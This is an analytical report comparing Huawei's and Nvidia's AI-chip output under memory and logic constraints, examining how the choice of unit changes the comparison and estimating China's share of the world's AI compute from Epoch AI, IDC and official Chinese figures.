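Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR. In this model, Nvidia's lead is its advantage in usable HBM multiplied by its advantage in compute per gigabyte.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's usable HBM, as a multiple of Huawei's | 73 | 11 |
| Nvidia's compute per gigabyte, as a multiple of Huawei's | 2.7 | 9 |
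| Nvidia's compute, as a multiple of Huawei's | about 200 | about 100 |
| Huawei's compute as a percentage of Nvidia's | 0.5% | 1% |

In the 2026 column, Huawei's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM have 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes in total. Nvidia would have 73 times as much, about 1.7 billion gigabytes, or 285 for each of its 5.9 million chips. Each thousand gigabytes supports about 5 H100-equivalents in Huawei's chips and 14 in Nvidia's.

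Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output of AI chips using Chinese-made HBM will grow about eightfold by 2028, to just under 1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output is projected to reach nearly 100 million, so Huawei's would rise only from 0.5 to 1 percent of Nvidia's. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

Memory accounts for much less of Huawei's gap with Nvidia in 2028 than in 2026. With as much usable HBM as Nvidia, Huawei could have made 37 percent as much compute in 2026, but only 11 percent as much in 2028. Epoch AI also reaches 11 percent in a scenario where Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it. That would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers it implausible. Controls on HBM are therefore the main constraint on Huawei now, while limits on its logic chips become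 more important later.

Epoch AI describes the rise from 2.7 to 9 as a growing disadvantage in chip performance. That is mostly fair, but part of the rise comes from how much memory each company chooses to put in its chips. Huawei's main chip in the 2028 model, the Ascend 960, has three times as much memory as the 96-gigabyte 950DT but only twice the compute, which alone lowers Huawei's compute per gigabyte by a third.

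Nvidia, by contrast, is considering a large cut to the memory in Rubin Ultra, its main chip in the 2028 model, because memory is so scarce. It originally planned about 1,000 gigabytes per chip, and Epoch AI assumes 256. With 1,000 gigabytes, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be about threefold instead of ninefold, and it would make far fewer chips from the same memory supply. Huawei's share would then be closer to 3 percent than 1 percent.

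Huawei could also put less memory in each chip. It would then need more logic dies to use the same amount of HBM, and SMIC's wafer output might become the bottleneck instead.

### Has the December 2025 forecast held up?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2025 output matched the 800,000 chips in McGuire's high case, and SemiAnalysis puts it at 805,000. McGuire had cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000. He may have assigned that range to the wrong year, since Patel and colleagues gave almost the same range for 2026.

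Huawei did about as well in 2025 as McGuire thought possible, and the ratio was still only about 5 percent, so his argument doesn't depend on Huawei doing badly.

For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips is halfway between McGuire's median of 1 million and his high case of 2 million. But its ratio of Huawei's computing power to Nvidia's is 3.8 percent, close to the 4 percent in McGuire's high case, because Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia is also lower. In H100-equivalents, McGuire's high case is about 1.3 million for Huawei and 33 million for Nvidia, and Epoch AI's estimates are about a third lower for both companies.

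The evidence on whether Huawei will ship 1.5 million chips in 2026 is mixed. It would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half of the year, 62 percent more than in the first half. That looks possible, and Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

But Huawei's account of which chips it was selling doesn't fit Epoch AI's estimate very well. In September 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists in Shanghai that there were not yet many 950PRs on the market, and that Huawei should begin supplying the 950DT in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (母 2026, *华为开创AI时代计算架构*). If so, most of the chips Huawei shipped in the first half of the year were probably 910Cs or older models. Yet Epoch AI allows for only 430,000 910Cs in the whole year. Huawei may have shipped chips that it made in 2025, or it may have had a larger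 stockpile of foreign memory than Epoch AI thought.

A delay to Huawei's 950DT chip would matter less than readers might expect. If all 320,000 units slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 730,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.2 percent of Nvidia's.

### The other Chinese makers

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC figures for the whole Chinese market reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Together with the two companies' market shares of 34 and 28 percent, these shipments imply a market of about 2 million chips in six months.

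| Company | Share of AI chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (owned by Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| All others | 19% |

T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped about 380,000 chips, two thirds as many as Huawei. Most were probably weaker than Huawei's. If each chip matched Cambricon's best, which is about a quarter of an H100-equivalent, they would add 28 percent to Huawei's compute. If every chip in the last row was also Chinese and equally powerful, the total increase would be 57 percent. Bernstein's estimate of 50 percent is near the top of this range.

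That puts China's total output in 2026 at 4.9 to 6 percent of Nvidia's. It would be about 3 to 4 percent of all American output if Google, AMD and Amazon still add as much to Nvidia's total as they did at the end of 2025.

The smaller chipmakers may not raise China's total by much as they grow, because several of them, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, want the same Chinese HBM as Huawei. While memory is the bottleneck, any HBM they get leaves less for Huawei.

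### A large share of a small total

In the same session with journalists, Xu said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was hard to measure, but that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia, based on the data Huawei could collect. IDC still had Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year. Xu was speaking in mid-September, so they could both be right, but Huawei has an obvious interest in claiming the lead. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, that Chinese makers together had passed half of their home market.

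Huawei has 28 percent of the AI market in China, the world's second largest, but makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. These percentages differ mainly because IDC's market shares count chips, regardless of how powerful they are. On Epoch AI's averages for 2026, a Huawei chip equals about 0.6 H100s and an Nvidia chip 3.9. Huawei's 572,000 chips therefore come to about 340,000 H100-equivalents, which Nvidia makes in five or six days. Even if all of them were the more powerful 910C, Nvidia would need only about a week to match them.

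The other reason is that the Chinese market is small compared with Nvidia's sales elsewhere, and US rules keep most of Nvidia's best chips out of it. Chinese makers can gain a larger share at home just because Nvidia sells less there. If Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 70 percent instead of 44, Huawei would have needed only about a fifth of its increase from the first half of 2025 to pass Nvidia in 2026.

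IDC's data isn't detailed enough to determine how much compute Nvidia sold in China. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether they included advanced chips such as the B300.

### Orders since September 2026

Xu said that Huawei was selling every Ascend chip it could make and that supply was still far from meeting demand in China. The orders support this, although Huawei has reason to overstate demand.

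The largest reported order is from DeepSeek. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), a newsletter item relaying a TechNews report, says DeepSeek is ordering 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, at an estimated cost of $2.56 billion. The evidence is thin, but if the report is right, the order equals half of all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. The chips would give DeepSeek about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, roughly what Nvidia produces in 31 hours.

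In September, Huawei was also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950 cards, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). Its rated compute is about 129,000 H100-equivalents, the same as 33,000 average Nvidia chips of 2026. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm, told journalists that within two years six or seven Chinese labs would be trying to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters and would need infrastructure on this scale. If each lab wanted 256,000 cards, they would need 1.5 to 1.8 million in total, at least as many as Huawei makes in a year.

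Other buyers are trying smaller suppliers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly plans to buy at least 50,000 chips for serving models from Shanghai's Iluvatar CoreX, according to Chen's *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (2026). Chinese companies also still want American chips. By October, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), the three companies had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 cards, twice the number of chips Huawei expected to ship all year.

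Xu said that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad while it was so short of chips. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei nevertheless began selling overseas customers access to Ascend 950 clusters on 30 November. This may mean that supply is improving, but it could just as well be a small service that Huawei wants for strategic reasons, since Xu had already mentioned supplying very small quantities to a few countries.

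### A faster roadmap

Huawei has moved its next chip forward since Epoch AI's study. In April 2026, slides from Huawei (2026) still scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. In September, the company split the chip into two versions. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

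The earlier date will probably not add much to the total compute Huawei can produce. By the specifications that Forrester reported in 2025, the 960 has twice the compute of a 950DT and twice its standard 144 gigabytes of memory. A fixed supply of HBM would therefore be enough for half as many 960s, with the same total compute. Compared with the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, total compute would fall by a third. Stronger chips are still useful to a developer, because a training run needs fewer of them. The 960PR could also add to the total if, like the 950PR, it uses memory that is easier to get.

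Huawei will probably use SMIC's next process for the Ascend 970 in 2028. Epoch AI expects that process to fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, but Huawei plans for the 970 to have four times the compute of the 950. Huawei will have to get most of the remaining increase from larger dies or more dies in each package. This makes each chip faster, but it uses more silicon and means each package can fail in more ways.

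### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's longer-term response is LogicFolding, a technique that splits a circuit between two logic dies and bonds one on top of the other, with dense copper connections between them. This fits twice as many transistors in the same footprint without making them smaller. Some signals also travel a short distance vertically instead of a long way across the die, which saves time and power. Huawei hopes to use the technique to match the density of a 1.4 nanometre process by 2031.

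Huawei is starting with Kirin, its line of phone chips, and reports that partial folding raised the density of the 2026 Kirin by 54 percent. Phone chips are sensible ones to learn on because they are small, produce little heat and sell in huge numbers. By October, Huawei had begun testing the 2027 version and had shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*.

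AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. In Epoch AI's yield example, about half of all two-die stacks would work with dies the size of a phone chip, but only about 1 percent would work with 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei could waste less by testing the dies first and stacking only good ones, but it would still throw away 88 percent of the large dies. AI chips are also harder to cool, since an Ascend draws hundreds of watts and a phone chip perhaps 10.

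China has some advantages in chip stacking, because its packaging companies have decades of experience and US rules don't explicitly cover many of the tools for bonding dies. But Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend with stacked logic until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation should have stacked logic in 2028, on a process with about twice the density of SMIC's. Between 2028 and 2030, Feynman would have nearly four times as many transistors as an Ascend in the same footprint.

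### How much could Huawei make in 2030?

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China could start 18 times as many HBM wafers a month at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. It would then be starting 2 million memory wafers a month, 30 percent of them for HBM. In one forecast that Epoch AI cites, China reaches only 1.4 million memory wafers a month.

In this scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. That is 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably make more by 2030. Epoch AI calls this a rough calculation, and it had to guess the specifications of the Ascend 980 because Huawei had published none.

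The scenario also assumes that Huawei can get enough logic dies, which is far less certain than it is today. An Ascend 950 uses about 1,600 square millimetres of logic silicon for each H100-equivalent. With 20 percent denser transistors and a yield of 35 percent, making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take roughly 53,000 to 80,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's total advanced capacity to be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Better designs and yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, and SMIC and Huawei are building more factories. But Huawei would need a large part of China's advanced logic production, which also has to supply Huawei's phones and every other Chinese chip designer.

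## How much does the answer depend on the unit of measurement?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 3.8 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, rating most chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For the same chips, Huawei's output would be 2 to 3 percent of Nvidia's by speed in 4-bit arithmetic, almost 6 percent by memory bandwidth, and 25 percent by number of chips.

### Eight bits or four

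Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Huawei's Ascend 950 does 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits (FP8) and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits (FP4), according to a keynote by Xu (2025), *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. The speed of Nvidia's B200 also doubles, from 4,500 to 9,000 trillion. The newer B300 matches the B200 at FP8, but its speed triples at FP4, to 13,500 trillion. It is therefore 4.5 times as fast as an Ascend 950 at FP8 and 6.75 times as fast at FP4.

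The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would get 21 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China at FP8, and 49 times as much at FP4, if nobody exported or smuggled AI chips to China. Its unit is a B300 running at FP8. At FP4, each B300 counts as three units, while Chinese chips count the same as at FP8. The American advantage grows by a factor of 2.3 instead of 3, probably because Google's and Amazon's chips make up a large part of American output and don't support 4-bit training.

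The figure of 49 is probably too high. The Institute for Progress assumed that Huawei's chips can't calculate at 4 bits (FP4), which is true of the 910C but not of the 950. Epoch AI estimates that 950s provide about 60 percent of Huawei's compute in 2026. If the 950s also double their speed at FP4, the American advantage falls to between 30 and 35 times, depending on how much the other Chinese makers produce.

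The same adjustment gives the range of 2 to 3 percent for Huawei and Nvidia alone. The lower end assumes that all of Nvidia's chips triple their speed at FP4, as the B300 does, and the upper end assumes that they only double it.

How much the unit matters depends on how widely developers use 4-bit arithmetic. At the end of 2025 they had barely started to use it in training. Most models were still trained at 16 bits, leading developers were moving to 8, and the Institute for Progress knew of no flagship model trained at 4. Nvidia had reported good results with FP4, a 4-bit format, but on a small model with 12 billion weights. OpenAI used FP4 for part of the training of its GPT-OSS model, but combined it with more precise numbers, so the calculations had to run at the chips' 8-bit speed.

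FP4 was further along in serving models than in training them, mostly as a way to store weights. Nvidia's older Hopper chips can store weights at 4 bits and calculate at 8, which halves the data they have to read from memory and gives them much of the benefit without 4-bit arithmetic. A B300's extra speed helps mainly in processing prompts, and only if the whole calculation can run at 4 bits. The Institute for Progress expected more companies to try this in 2026. FP8 was clearly the better basis for comparing training capacity in late 2025, but the case for it has probably weakened as Blackwell chips have spread.

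### Multiplying by the number of bits

Total processing performance (TPP) is meant to correct for format by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 8 bits | TPP at 8 bits | Trillion operations per second, 4 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1,500 | 12,000 | not supported | – |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
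| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 13,500 | 54,000 |

The correction works for the Ascend 950 and the B200, but not for the B300, whose speed triples when the number of bits halves from 8 to 4. Analysts usually quote a chip's highest TPP, which for the B300 is the 4-bit figure. By that measure, the B300 has 6.75 times the TPP of an Ascend 950, the same as the ratio of their FP4 speeds. A developer who trains at 8 bits would get only 4.5 times the speed of an Ascend 950. The B300 version in Nvidia's large racks is slightly faster, with a TPP of 60,000.

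TPP also treats two 4-bit operations as equal to one 8-bit operation, whatever precision the developer needs. The 950 is a third slower than the 910C for 8-bit work but a third faster for work that can run at 4 bits, because the 910C has to do that work at 8 bits. The 950's low TPP, which McGuire took as a sign of trouble in Chinese chipmaking, doesn't reflect this advantage.

Huawei's projections show a similar split. Xu said a system of 8,192 Ascend 950s would train models 17 times as fast as the existing system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, and serve them 26.5 times as fast. The new system has 21 times as many chips, so each 950 would do about 80 percent as much training as a 910C and 124 percent as much serving. McGuire is right about the silicon, but a buyer who wants chips for serving would still prefer the 950.

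### Memory bandwidth

To generate text, the chips must reread the model's weights for every token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, uses 37 billion weights per token, or 37 gigabytes at 8 bits. The Ascend 950DT's memory moves 4 terabytes per second, so it can deliver those weights about 108 times a second. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the logic die does about 8 trillion operations per second, less than 1 percent of its rated speed, and is idle the rest of the time. A real deployment spreads the model over many chips, but the proportion stays the same.

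Operators can generate more tokens per chip by answering many requests at once, because the chips then read the model's weights once for several users. But each user waits longer for each token, and the chips must still read stored data separately for each conversation. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on Huawei's 384-chip system in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. With 96 requests per chip and just under 50 milliseconds per token, each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second. When they required a token every 15 milliseconds, each chip could handle only 8 requests and generated 538 tokens per second.

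Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will provide 1.4 percent as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028, compared with 0.5 and 1 percent as much compute. Huawei's 2026 chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory than Nvidia's, so its bandwidth disadvantage that year comes entirely from having less memory. By 2028, Nvidia should have 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Huawei and 9 times as much compute per gigabyte.

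Those percentages leave out the 910C and the 950PR, which don't use Chinese HBM. The 910C has a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second and the 950PR 1.6, according to Tom's Hardware. Based on Epoch AI's chip counts, Huawei's full output in 2026 would have about 5.7 percent of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's.

### Rated and achieved speed

All these units are based on chips' rated speed rather than the speed they achieve in use. In the most quoted test of the difference, DeepSeek researchers found that the Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. McGuire names the H100 as the comparison chip in his main text and the H200 in an appendix. The two have the same rated speed, but the H200 has faster memory.

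The 910C's rating is 76 to 81 percent of the H100's, depending on the source, so the finding means it delivers about a quarter less than its rating suggests. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) calculated that the 910C reached about 80 percent of its own rated speed, which looks too high. They based this on 60 percent of the H100's rated speed, but they also cite tests in which the H100 reached only 70 to 75 percent of that rating. If DeepSeek compared achieved speeds, the 910C reached only 56 to 60 percent of its own rated speed.

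Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, got much better results. When they served DeepSeek-R1, a 910C processed prompts at 90 percent of the speed published for an H100 and generated text at 89 percent. The 910C used 8-bit whole numbers instead of FP8, and the model scored about as well on 16 benchmarks as it did through DeepSeek's own service.

Huawei's engineers had tuned their software closely to one model and one system, and they compared their results with those others had published for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's best published text-generation figure for the H800, a version of the H100 for China, was 20 percent higher than Huawei's. Still, a 910C can clearly do better than 60 percent when experts prepare the work carefully. Huawei's 2026 output would fall from 3.8 to about 3 percent of Nvidia's if the DeepSeek result applied to all of Huawei's chips, and rise to about 4.5 percent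 if the Huawei result did. Both estimates are rough because neither test included an Ascend 950 or a Blackwell.

Nvidia's CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips, had been in use for about twelve years when Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN as unstable, buggy and poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other large customers to help move their training code from CUDA, but most developers don't have that kind of help.

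Training seems to be harder. Epoch AI writes that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. Training on Ascend is possible, though. The Chinese company iFlytek reportedly trained a language model entirely on domestic hardware by January 2024, and Huawei has trained several of its own. But as of July 2025, Huawei's disclosed runs had used several thousand chips, while leading American developers used far more.

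The software gap could narrow faster than the hardware gap. Huawei promised in 2025 to make most of CANN open source, and it built support for CUDA's style of programming into the Ascend 950's hardware. Chinese developers also have a strong reason to help Huawei fix problems, since they can't get enough Nvidia chips. Software can greatly change the speed of identical hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

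### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 in a single rack. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, should connect 8,192.

Large systems suit models like DeepSeek-R1, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and read, but the chips must constantly exchange small messages. On the CloudMatrix 384, Zuo and colleagues could put a single expert on each logic die. They report that bandwidth between chips in different servers is less than 3 percent lower than between chips in the same server. This probably explains part of their good results and is the best evidence that Huawei's approach works.

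The case for Huawei's 8,192-chip system still rests mostly on specifications. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the system Nvidia planned for 2026. Nvidia's system has 72 chips, so Huawei would use 114 times as many, and each Nvidia chip would have the computing power of 17 Huawei chips. Huawei's system would fill 160 cabinets.

Xu gave its total bandwidth between chips as 16 petabytes per second. Epoch AI calculates that this is about 1 terabyte per second in each direction per chip, slightly more than in Nvidia's Blackwell racks. But in an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei's figure is only the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and data going to a distant chip passes through shared links, which can become congested.

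To judge how serious this is, a buyer would need to know the bandwidth between any two chips and the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. Huawei publishes neither figure. Good software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, so the system may still perform well on some work.

Huawei also has too few chips to build many of these systems. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only 39 of them. Even in McGuire's high-production case, Huawei could build about 600 by the end of 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 of its much smaller racks.

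### Cost and power

Huawei's disadvantage is smaller per dollar than per chip. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much 4-bit compute per dollar and 2.25 times as much 8-bit compute, but the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. The Ascend price is a guess, and DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 of the chips works out at $16,000 each, which would put Huawei ahead on bandwidth per dollar. But prices are a poor guide to national totals as long as Huawei sells every chip it can make.

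The B300 does 1.8 to 1.9 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as the 910C, based on Blablová and Rahman's figures. This advantage matters most where electricity is scarce, but McGuire counts power generation among the areas where China matches or surpasses the United States.

The output figures below use Epoch AI's chip counts for 2026. The figures per dollar and per watt compare single chips.

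| Unit | Huawei as a percentage of Nvidia | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25% | How many chips does each company have to assemble? |
| 8-bit speed | 3.8% | How much training could the chips do with the methods of late 2025? |
| 4-bit speed | 2–3% | How much could they do if developers moved entirely to 4-bit arithmetic? |
| TPP | 2.5–3.8% | How does output compare when each chip uses its best format? |
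| Memory bandwidth | 5.7% | How much text could the chips generate? |
| 8-bit speed, adjusted for tests of the 910C | 3–4.5% | How much useful work might developers get? |
| 8-bit speed per dollar | 44% | What does a fixed budget buy, if chips are available? |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 52–55% | What can a data centre do with a fixed power supply? |

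## How much of the world's AI compute do Chinese companies own?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent. Google alone owned about 25 percent, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, owned about 850,000.

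### How Epoch AI divides up the chips

Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or deployed since 2022, then assigns those chips to owners. Google's and Amazon's chips are easy to assign because both companies kept the chips they designed. Nvidia's are much harder because it has many customers and rarely names them.

Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, which give Microsoft about 21 percent of the revenue, and then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share from 11 to 13 percent because the lower figure implied that Meta spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI building boom. Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's chip count from the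 power capacity of its data centres. That count implies revenue of $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

Mistakes in dividing chips among American companies wouldn't change the Chinese share, which depends only on the world total and on sales to China. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales to China at about 400,000 H100-equivalents, based on revenue from chips designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20, plus 10 to 20 percent of the A100s sold before the first export controls. AMD's 2025 sales to China add only about 32,500 chips. Nearly all the rest of China's compute, perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, must come from Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI assigns all of these chips to China and assumes that Huawei sold every one, which it admits may be wrong.

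The Nvidia total can be low even though Chinese companies bought many Nvidia chips, because the H20, a Hopper-generation chip, has only a seventh of the H100's rated speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) cites estimates from press reports that Tencent bought 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024 and that ByteDance had about 310,000 by the end of that year. If all 540,000 were H20s, they would equal 77,000 H100s. The H20 has fast memory, though, and matches the H100 in some serving work, so 5 percent probably understates China's share of serving capacity.

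### What the 5 percent leaves out

Epoch AI's 5 percent figure excludes smuggled chips and all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The April 2026 ownership estimate also excludes every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei, although Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data now covers Cambricon. If the smaller makers add 33 to 50 percent to Huawei's compute, as the estimates for 2025 suggest, including them would raise the Chinese share by 1 to 2 percentage points. This is a rough upper range because it applies the 2025 percentages to chips from earlier years too.

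A smaller correction raises the Chinese share by about a quarter of a percentage point. Nine days after publishing the 5 percent figure, Epoch AI found that it had counted about 1 million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips twice in the total (*Changelog*, 2026).

The estimate also counts chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before they are in use. Assuming a one-quarter delay, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, compared with 20 million sold.

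Epoch AI's ownership data end with the fourth quarter of 2025. Its closest thing to an update is an October 2026 study of customs records, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*. According to the study, about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The study counts chips by destination rather than by owner, so the difference between 5 and 10 percent doesn't mean that the Chinese share doubled in 2026.

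### Where the 15 percent comes from

The other common estimate is that China has 15 percent of the world's AI compute and the United States about 75 percent. Both numbers come from the dataset of AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues published in April 2025. These are shares of the computing power in the systems the researchers could find, which had only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity.

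The researchers searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. They used GPT-4o to extract the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible systems from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked the results by hand. They added systems from company announcements and from the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Two Chinese-speaking analysts also searched for systems in China. The researchers withheld the method for that search because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had lost their content or begun serving malware.

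To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus and, when it opened, be at least 1 percent as fast as the world's leading AI supercomputer. The analysis of country shares uses 470 systems.

Because the dataset covers so little, one system can change the result. In March 2025, the Chinese systems in the dataset could together do 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, could do slightly more by itself. Without Colossus, China's share would have been almost 19 percent.

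The dataset also covers some owners' chips far less completely than others'. It includes about 43 percent of Meta's chips but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself, and none of the 200,000 H100s Amazon reportedly acquired in 2024. Google is the world's largest owner of AI compute, so the dataset probably understates the American share.

Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used a later version of the data, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds. The American figures are lower bounds too, so China's true share is higher than 15 percent only if the dataset misses a larger fraction of China's compute than of everyone else's.

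Pilz and colleagues think their country shares are reliable because they checked the Chinese total against an estimate by IDC, which put China's compute at 7.25 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the end of 2024. Their dataset included 20 percent of that. They found no similar totals for other countries, but coverage was probably lower elsewhere, because they estimate that the dataset includes about 10 percent of the performance of all AI chips produced and 15 percent of the chips owned by the largest companies. Scaling up the dataset by those percentages and comparing the result with IDC's total gives China 6 to 9 percent of the world's compute.

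China's share also depends on the unit. The 15 percent figure is based on speed at 16 bits. Pilz and colleagues also converted the same systems into H100-equivalents using each chip's fastest format, which gives 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. By that measure, China's share is at most 11 percent. The drop is probably so large because many Chinese owners announced a single speed for a system without naming its chips, so the researchers had no 8-bit speed to use.

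Later writers often dropped these limits. The Institute for Progress wrote that roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute is deployed in the United States, and Epoch AI's web page gives the shares as percentages of "global GPU cluster performance". Dropping the limits made little difference to the American figure, since the customs study arrived at 72 percent by a different method. The 15 percent figure for China is harder to defend as a share of the world total, and it is almost certainly too high for ownership at the end of 2025.

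### China's official count

China publishes its own figure for what it calls intelligent computing power, measured in EFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second). Xiong Jijun, a deputy minister of industry and information technology, gave the total as 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, reports the same number from the ministry.

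English-language reports of the ministry's figures usually leave out the number format, but it is almost certainly 16 bits. IDC's 16-bit total for China at the end of 2024 was 725 EFLOPS, just below the ministry's 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025 (Digital China Summit, 2025). The ministry also seems to publish a second series in a more precise format, which put China's intelligent computing power at only 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 (Fujian government, 2025). Comparing the 90 with the 748 would wrongly suggest that China's AI compute grew eightfold in three months.

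An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so 788 EFLOPS equals about 797,000 H100s.

| Date | Official count (EFLOPS) | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 748 | 0.76 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 |
| Reported in April 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 |

The last three counts come from GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026), The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), and the Digital China Summit (2026).

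In June 2025, China had between 6 and 7 percent of the world's AI compute, or 0.8 million out of about 12 million. The 12 million is the December total of 20 million minus the chips sold in the second half of the year. Dividing 0.8 million by the December total would give only 4 percent, because the world's compute grew very fast in those six months. At the end of 2025, the official count was 8 percent of all the compute sold, or 10 percent of what was probably operating.

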